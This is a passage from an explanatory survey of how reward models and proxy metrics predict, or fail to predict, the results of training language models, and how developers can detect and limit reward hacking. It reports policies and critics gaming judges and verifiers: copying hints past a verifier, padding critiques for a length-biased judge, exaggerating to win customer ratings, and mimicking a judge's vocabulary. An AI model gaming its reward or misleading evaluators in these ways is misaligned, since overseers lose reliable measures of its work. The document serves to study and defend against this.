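1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena.
2. Each of nine reward models scored all the responses. The top-scoring response to a prompt became the "chosen" one, and a response from a random place in the ranking became the "rejected" one.
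3. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each of the nine resulting datasets. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs and doesn't generate new responses during training.
4. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine trained models and three untouched ones.

The nine training runs differed only in the reward model. Accuracy in the table is how often the reward model scored a correct response higher than an incorrect one, and chance is 50%.

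| Reward model | Accuracy, average of five tasks | Accuracy, programming only | Arena rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 68% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 44% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 74% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 54% | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 52% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 59% | 1173 |
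| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 58% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 49% | 1172 |

The ratings have margins of error of about 10 points, so only the top four models clearly beat the starting model. The best gain, 38 points, corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Nemotron, by far the largest reward model, produced no measurable gain.

Frick and colleagues also measured how often each reward model agreed with 16,038 earlier Arena votes. This preference accuracy predicted the final ratings better than accuracy on tasks with known answers did. They report that its correlation with the final ratings was 0.77 overall, and 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompts. For tasks with known answers, the published figures show correlations of about 0.60 for the five-task average, 0.75 for mathematics alone and 0.41 for programming.

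With only nine reward models, these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.77, and from about −0.1 to 0.9 for one of 0.60. Preference accuracy also had a built-in advantage, because both it and the final ratings were based on Arena votes. A reward model that favors the same style as the voters will agree with their past votes and also train a policy that wins new ones.

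When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with preference data fell, but those with task data did not change. We would expect this if shared taste explained part of the advantage, although the drop was small.

The reward model InternLM2-7B scored the wrong program above the right one more often than the reverse, yet the model trained with it ranked third in human votes. A developer who wanted a coding assistant would have chosen badly by relying on those votes.

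Some ways of scoring a reward model had almost no correlation with the final ratings. One was to rank the 20 language models behind the earlier votes by the reward model's choices and measure how closely that ranking matched the voters'. A reward model may correctly rank one language model above another and still be unable to pick the better of two responses from the same model, which this training required.

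### Best-of-K curves

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show how well a reward model performs under stronger selection, so Frick and colleagues drew 32 responses to each problem and took the one the reward model scored highest from each random group of K. A best-of-K curve plots how often that response is correct as K grows.

Suppose 30% of responses are right, and 5% are wrong in a way that the reward model likes best of all. Otherwise it always ranks right responses above wrong ones. It then picks a right response if the group contains at least one and none of the specially favored wrong ones, which has a probability of

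0.95^K − 0.65^K

A perfect reward model succeeds whenever the group contains a right response, with a probability of 1 − 0.7^K.

| Group size K | Perfect reward model | Flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 63% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 44% |
| 32 | 100% | 19% |

In the experiment, many reward models showed this kind of overoptimization on MBPP+, the set of short Python exercises. Response length may be part of the reason. A baseline that favors the longer response picked the correct program only 31% of the time, so a reward model that favored longer responses would have tended to pick incorrect ones.

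These curves were not the best predictors of the Arena ratings, but DPO gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model than reinforcement learning does. Frick and colleagues suggest that the curves may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

### Choosing responses is easier to predict than training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where most categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety, require picking the best of four responses. They then used each model to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter policy. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses on seven other tests.

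The same policy was trained by reinforcement learning with 17 different reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Above a fairly low threshold, therefore, a reward model's higher benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy's test results.

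Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built from a different model than the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained the Tulu 3 policy poorly, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

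This advice applies to the reward model used in training. For a held-out check, a reward model with different pretraining is safer, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same responses.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a different team from the one behind the disputed experiment on misleading evaluators, found a similar contrast. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. Each took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies. For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

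(gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score)

A proxy's accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.64 under reinforcement learning, accounting for about 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. Accuracy on mathematics prompts partly predicted best-of-n results in mathematics (a rank correlation of 0.61) but barely predicted reinforcement learning results there (0.15).

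Predicting downstream results is even harder when users want different things. In Ma, Gao and colleagues' *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), both responses to a question are good in general, but only one suits the particular user. Across six reward models, accuracy on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. The paper calls the benchmark a faithful predictor because it beat two alternatives, but six reward models are too few, and the correlations too low, to support that claim.

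### Reward errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some matter much more in training than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which ones. In the simplest version of their model, each response has an adjustable score, called a logit, that determines its probability. Training changes the logit at a rate of

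probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training therefore makes a response with a below-average reward less likely, and it usually matters little whether the reward model scored it slightly too low or far too low. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect, because the low probability of those responses keeps the change small.

This is compatible with Gans's example, in which a response with a 2% starting probability took over completely, because Gans calculated where optimization ends up if nothing stops it. The proof by Shang and colleagues covers a limited amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the response must be for the guarantee to hold.

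An error in the reward model can even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. If training uses the true rewards, the logit of the mediocre response grows at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, while that of the best response grows at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy moves quickly toward the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gave that response −1, only the best response's logit would grow.

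Task scores that award partial credit can cause the same problem. The researchers trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When each instruction earned half a point and one was much easier for the model, it sometimes learned only the easy one. Giving credit only when the model followed both instructions could then teach it both.

Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust accuracy so that a wrong ranking no longer counts against a reward model if the worse responses all score below the policy's average. They tested it on 13 reward models and four policies, using a gold reward model as the truth. The adjusted measure usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. No accuracy measure yet accounts well for how a reward model's value depends on the policy and the training method.

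### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they choose a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

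A reward model might correctly prefer a comforting reply to a cold one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were based on reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Across the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy correlated with the results of training at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. However, the study covered only a handful of reward models, and the researchers had trained several of them with or without a reward for good reasons. The models' accuracies were also close together, which makes any correlation with accuracy look weaker. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and checked the reasoning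 against them.

The same experiments show that the trade-off OpenAI saw with InstructGPT persists. The table compares the policy before training with two versions, each trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model used for the last column had also learned to give sound reasons. AI judges, standing in for people, produced the two chat scores.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF, reward model taught verdicts only | After RLHF, reward model taught verdicts and reasons |
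|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 |
| Average of all eight tests | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so a single drop there could be partly due to chance. But Lai and colleagues trained six versions of the policy in their main comparison, and all six improved on both chat tests and got worse on AIME 2025 and GPQA. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement every time.

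### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would merge

In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, hurried evaluators approved programs that failed the full tests. The opposite also happens, when human experts reject code that passes the tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared human judgment with test results on SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

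Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Acceptance was on average 35 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. Even with the adjustment, the reviewers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

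How to interpret the gap depends on why the changes were rejected. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had passed incorrect code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. For these, the test results were correct, because the tests check only behavior.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the gap may well have changed since.

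### Turning maintainers' judgment into a task score

Developers can't ask maintainers to review every version of a model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead asked maintainers to write down in advance what would make them accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare.

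A change that fails any of the criteria designated as blockers scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score over all the criteria. Besides running ordinary tests, the grader checks whether the model changed only the files it needed to. It also runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code doesn't detect the problem. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

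One task asks for a new function that handles every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the program's behavior would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The maintainer classed this as a flaw that must be fixed before the code can be merged.

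Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which came out in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. The table gives the scores at launch.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

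Models that score within 8 points of one another on the older version are up to 22 points apart on the new one, and SWE-2 falls from third place to last. The comparison can't show how much of the change comes from stricter standards, because the tasks also became bigger and more varied.

Mergeability grading combines expert judgment with a check that anyone who has the tasks can repeat, but it is still a proxy for the maintainers' decision. Lu and colleagues claim 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark, though they say in one place that the figure covers only wrongly accepted solutions and in another that it covers all misclassifications. A blind review of the passing changes, like METR's, would be a more direct check, but their announcement doesn't report one. The part that a language model grades could also become a target if developers start to train on it.

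### How a developer can read a disagreement

When a task has a checkable result, as in mathematics or factual questions, the task score is usually the better guide, because votes partly measure how convincing an answer is. For writing, advice and conversation, votes usually deserve more weight, since the tests cover little of what users want. Software needs both tests and expert review, because a maintainer cares about what the code does and how easy it will be to change.

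The direction of a disagreement suggests where to look first.

| What the developer sees | Likely explanations | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Votes rise, task scores stay flat | Better style or tone; more persuasive errors | Adjust the votes for style, and have experts check the facts in a sample |
| Votes rise, task scores fall | Lost ability; answers in a format the grader can't read | Grade some of the failed answers by hand |
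| Task scores rise, votes stay flat | A real gain on problems that voters rarely pose; answers that are right but hard to follow; a faulty test | Ask for votes on prompts like those in the test, and try new problems |
| Tests pass, experts reject the work | Tests that miss errors; standards that the tests don't cover | Sort the rejections by reason, as METR did |

Average scores can hide the most informative cases, which are wrong answers that people preferred to right ones. If the same responses have been both voted on and checked for correctness, a developer can find these cases. Reading a few dozen will often show which feature led people to prefer them, and the developer can then check whether the reward model favors it too.

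## Ways to make the measures harder to game

A developer can learn what fooled the raters by reading the wrong answers they preferred, but the next model will learn to exploit the same weakness unless the developer changes something. The developer can give raters better information, correct a known bias, audit the verifier, or test the proxy before training. Researchers have measured the benefits of each remedy and found ways each one fails.

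### More time, expertise and help for raters

The graduate students' recheck of Arena votes suggested that raters catch more errors when they have more time, but even experienced raters with plenty of time miss some. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, yet language models caught substantially more of the bugs.

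The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from a model's critique and could edit or delete its comments, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

Help from a model can also make raters repeat its mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers, covering topics such as factual accuracy, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

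A second kind of help, in which a Gemini model split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. Accuracy showed a similar drop on the questions Gemini got wrong. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

Showing raters a critique can weaken a held-out measure even when it raises their average accuracy, if it leads them to miss more of the model's errors, because human votes are most useful where the model is wrong. Developers could ask raters for a verdict before showing them the critique. Zhou's AI judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write its own answer first, though people may not respond the same way.

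### A critic that argues against every answer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that debate helps judges only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate also helps during training, when the policy is learning to exploit the judge.

The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge gave eight verdicts per solution. If six favored the solution, the policy received a reward of 0.75 as author and 0.25 as critic. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

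Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the answer key. Without the critic, accuracy soon fell while the reward kept rising, but with it, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

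The critic can also game the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly.

### Judgments made after the consequences

People usually rate an answer before acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that RLHF therefore rewards immediate approval rather than how well the advice works. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with an AI model and found above-average thumbs-up rates for those that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs or decisions. Ratings were lower in groups of conversations that often showed signs of regret.

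In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting the feedback later. They used a simulated shop like the one in "Machine Bullshit", where a chatbot knows the products' features and the customer doesn't.

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television really has 8K resolution.
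3. A simulated evaluator compares two such visits, taking the outcomes into account.
4. The chatbot trains on these preferences.

A chatbot can raise a customer's expectations by exaggerating, but exaggeration won't improve the simulated outcome if the simulator never sees the conversation. So even an inaccurate simulation need not reward the chatbot for misleading the customer.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot immediately after deciding whether to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

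| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, which was far more useful.

Shopping is an easy case because the outcome is clear and comes quickly. The results of medical or career advice can take years to appear and depend on many other things. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations. A developer can also ask real users again after a week or a month, but many won't reply, and those who do may not be typical.

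### A proxy that keeps learning from an expert

Training can require on the order of 100,000 scores, far more than an expert can provide. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained policies against a proxy for an expert and updated the proxy as the policy changed. One policy wrote short stories, and the other planned AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, writing a critique and giving a score for each response it reviewed.

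In one version, the proxy was a copy of the small model with grading instructions based on the critiques. Every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 responses. If the average had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, the researchers stopped training and updated the proxy. They checked this frequently because overoptimization was hard to reverse. In the other version, they fine-tuned the proxy on new critiques at fixed intervals.

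The table shows how much of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores each version achieved, and how many times fewer expert reviews it needed.

| Proxy | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Instructions updated from critiques | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

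The written critiques mattered a lot. In the story task, a proxy trained only on the expert's scores, without the critiques, led to overoptimization within 200 steps of every update. Updating the instructions stopped helping after the first round, so updating a proxy doesn't always fix it.

The expert in these experiments was a model, so anything that fooled it counted as success. This is also the main weakness of gold-model studies. Even direct training on the expert's scores eventually caused mode collapse, where a policy loses most of its variety. Ye and Benton had to decide by hand when to end those runs.

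### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

If a reward model favors long answers, a developer can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues used

adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, the length penalty for a 20-token caveat is 1.6 points. Omitting the caveat increases the policy's total reward unless the caveat adds more than 1.6 points to the reward model's score, so a length penalty can also encourage overconfidence.

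| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

RLHF without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer could easily have missed the damage, because the answers became shorter as intended and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change.

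Correcting a bias in a reward model can move the bias rather than remove it, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, as in standard reward-model benchmarks, can reliably distinguish substitution from a successful correction, even if the true quality of every response is known. The policy's behavior after training depends on its starting point, and a fixed set may contain few responses like those the trained policy will produce. None of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved.

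One recommendation is that the developer use the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, ideally with two different starting models. The developer should then measure correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. These measurements can't rule out a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

### Auditing the verifier

A verifier's own records can't show which wrong answers it accepted, so someone has to check a sample by other means. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests this on a task where a small model must replace a sequence of digits according to a rule. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt includes a hint in which those two are right but earlier digits are wrong, so copying the hint earns full reward.

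After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers audited accepted answers during training and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely. They removed the part of this adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate, so probability moved from wrong accepted answers to right ones. Auditing every accepted answer raised final accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

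Auditing a quarter of the cases was probably enough because the model used the same trick on every problem, so what it learned from each audited case also applied to the others. One-off errors would be harder to correct this way.

Auditing only accepted answers also misses correct answers that the verifier rejected, and the theory behind the correction assumes there are none. Auditing must continue throughout training because a correction that works for one version of the policy may not work for a later one. If the auditor makes the same mistake as the verifier, the audit won't catch it.

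Small audits also miss rare errors. If 300 randomly chosen accepted answers are all correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But an exploit that appears in one accepted answer in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in such a sample.

### Forecasting the gain from light optimization

A developer may be able to reject a poor proxy before training anything. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate how much human ratings will rise if a policy shifts slightly toward responses with high proxy scores. If K is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, then for small K

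gain in human rating ≈ A√K + BK

Here A is √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the proxy scores. B depends on how people rate the items with extreme proxy scores. If B is negative, the gain starts to level off. The curve then has the same form as the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, but the developer estimates it before optimizing.

With invented values of A = 0.42 and B = −0.3, the expected gain at K = 0.10 is 0.133 − 0.030, or about 0.10 rating points. Two proxies with the same correlation can differ in B, so correlation alone isn't enough to predict the gain.

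To estimate A and B, the developer needs at least two human ratings of each item. Choi and colleagues tested the method on SummEval, a collection of summaries with several ratings each. One rater's scores served as the proxy, and the other raters' scores as the measure of quality. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At K = 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 points. The prediction was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 for a prediction that used only A.

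These gains came from reweighting existing summaries, not from training a model. A separate test with a trained policy used another reward model in place of human raters, and the gain was only about half of what ideal reweighting would give.

The main limitation is that the researchers checked the forecast only up to K = 0.10. Even best-of-two sampling reaches a K of about 0.19, and the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had K values of 14 and 18. The method therefore can't be used to decide when to stop a full training run, but it can show that a proxy is too weak to be worth using. Rating 300 items a second time takes only 300 more judgments.

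### A procedure for one training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a general assistant against a reward model for 1,000 steps. The sample sizes and intervals below are reasonable starting points, not results from a study.

Before training, the developer divides the prompts, test problems and raters into separate groups for training, monitoring and one final test. A small set of repeated ratings shows whether the proxy is worth using, and best-of-16 sampling shows which features score well on the proxy under stronger selection. The developer also writes down the stopping rule, since it's tempting to explain away bad results later.

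The measures need to stay separate from the score being optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. Only a separate measure, the system's precision at finding defects, showed that the system had not improved.

| Measure | How to keep it separate | When to check | Warning sign |
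|---|---|---|---|
| Second reward model | Different pretraining; labels from other raters | Every 50 steps | Its score stalls or falls while the proxy reward rises |
| Task score | Private problems; a verifier not used in training | Every 50 steps | A drop of more than two standard errors |
| Length, confidence, agreement with false claims | Monitoring prompts only | Every 50 steps | A steady shift without better task scores |
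| 400 blind votes against the starting model | Raters who didn't label the training data | Every 200 steps | The win rate falls, or rises while audits get worse |
| Expert audit of 100 responses | Random selection; no view of the votes or scores | Before training and every 200 steps | More responses contain serious errors |
| Final test | Prompts, problems and raters not used before | Once, on the chosen version | Results well below those from monitoring |

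If only the two reward models diverge, the developer should run the next human check early, because either model could be wrong. A fall in the task score or the win rate, or a rise in audited errors, is more serious. The developer should pause, repeat the measurement on new prompts and, if the result holds, return to the last version before the decline. Repeating the measurement matters because, with 20 independent checks of one measure, chance alone would produce at least one drop of two or more standard errors in about 37% of runs.

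When votes and audited errors both rise, that is the clearest sign that the policy is learning to persuade, and the developer should go by the expert audit. The developer should also stop training if the proxy reward keeps rising through two human checks while nothing else improves, since more training would add risk without a visible benefit.

The final test is necessary because the developer has used the monitoring results to choose a version. If that version fails, the developer needs either new test data or a protected system such as the reusable holdout before trying again.

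The five rounds of voting take 2,000 votes, and a final test might take another 2,500. At $1 to $10 per vote, they would cost $4,500 to $45,000. Six audits of 100 responses each and a final audit of 300 take 225 hours at 15 minutes per response, or $22,500 at an assumed $100 an hour. The total is roughly $27,000 to $67,500, plus the cost of writing private problems and training the second reward model.

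These checks will still miss small changes. With 400 votes, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If about 20% of responses contain serious errors, comparing two audits of 100 responses each would usually reveal a rise of 20 points but could easily miss a rise of 5. Harmful behavior toward a small group of users might never appear in the samples.

Larger samples won't reveal errors that every measure shares. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working without help were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors were independent. Even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have failed on that 22%.

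Suppose a medical guideline has changed, but the raters, the answer key and the experts' training all reflect the old one. Every measure will reward the outdated advice, and scores will rise as the policy gives it more consistently. Patient outcomes could later reveal the error, but only if someone collects them and the harm is large enough to notice.
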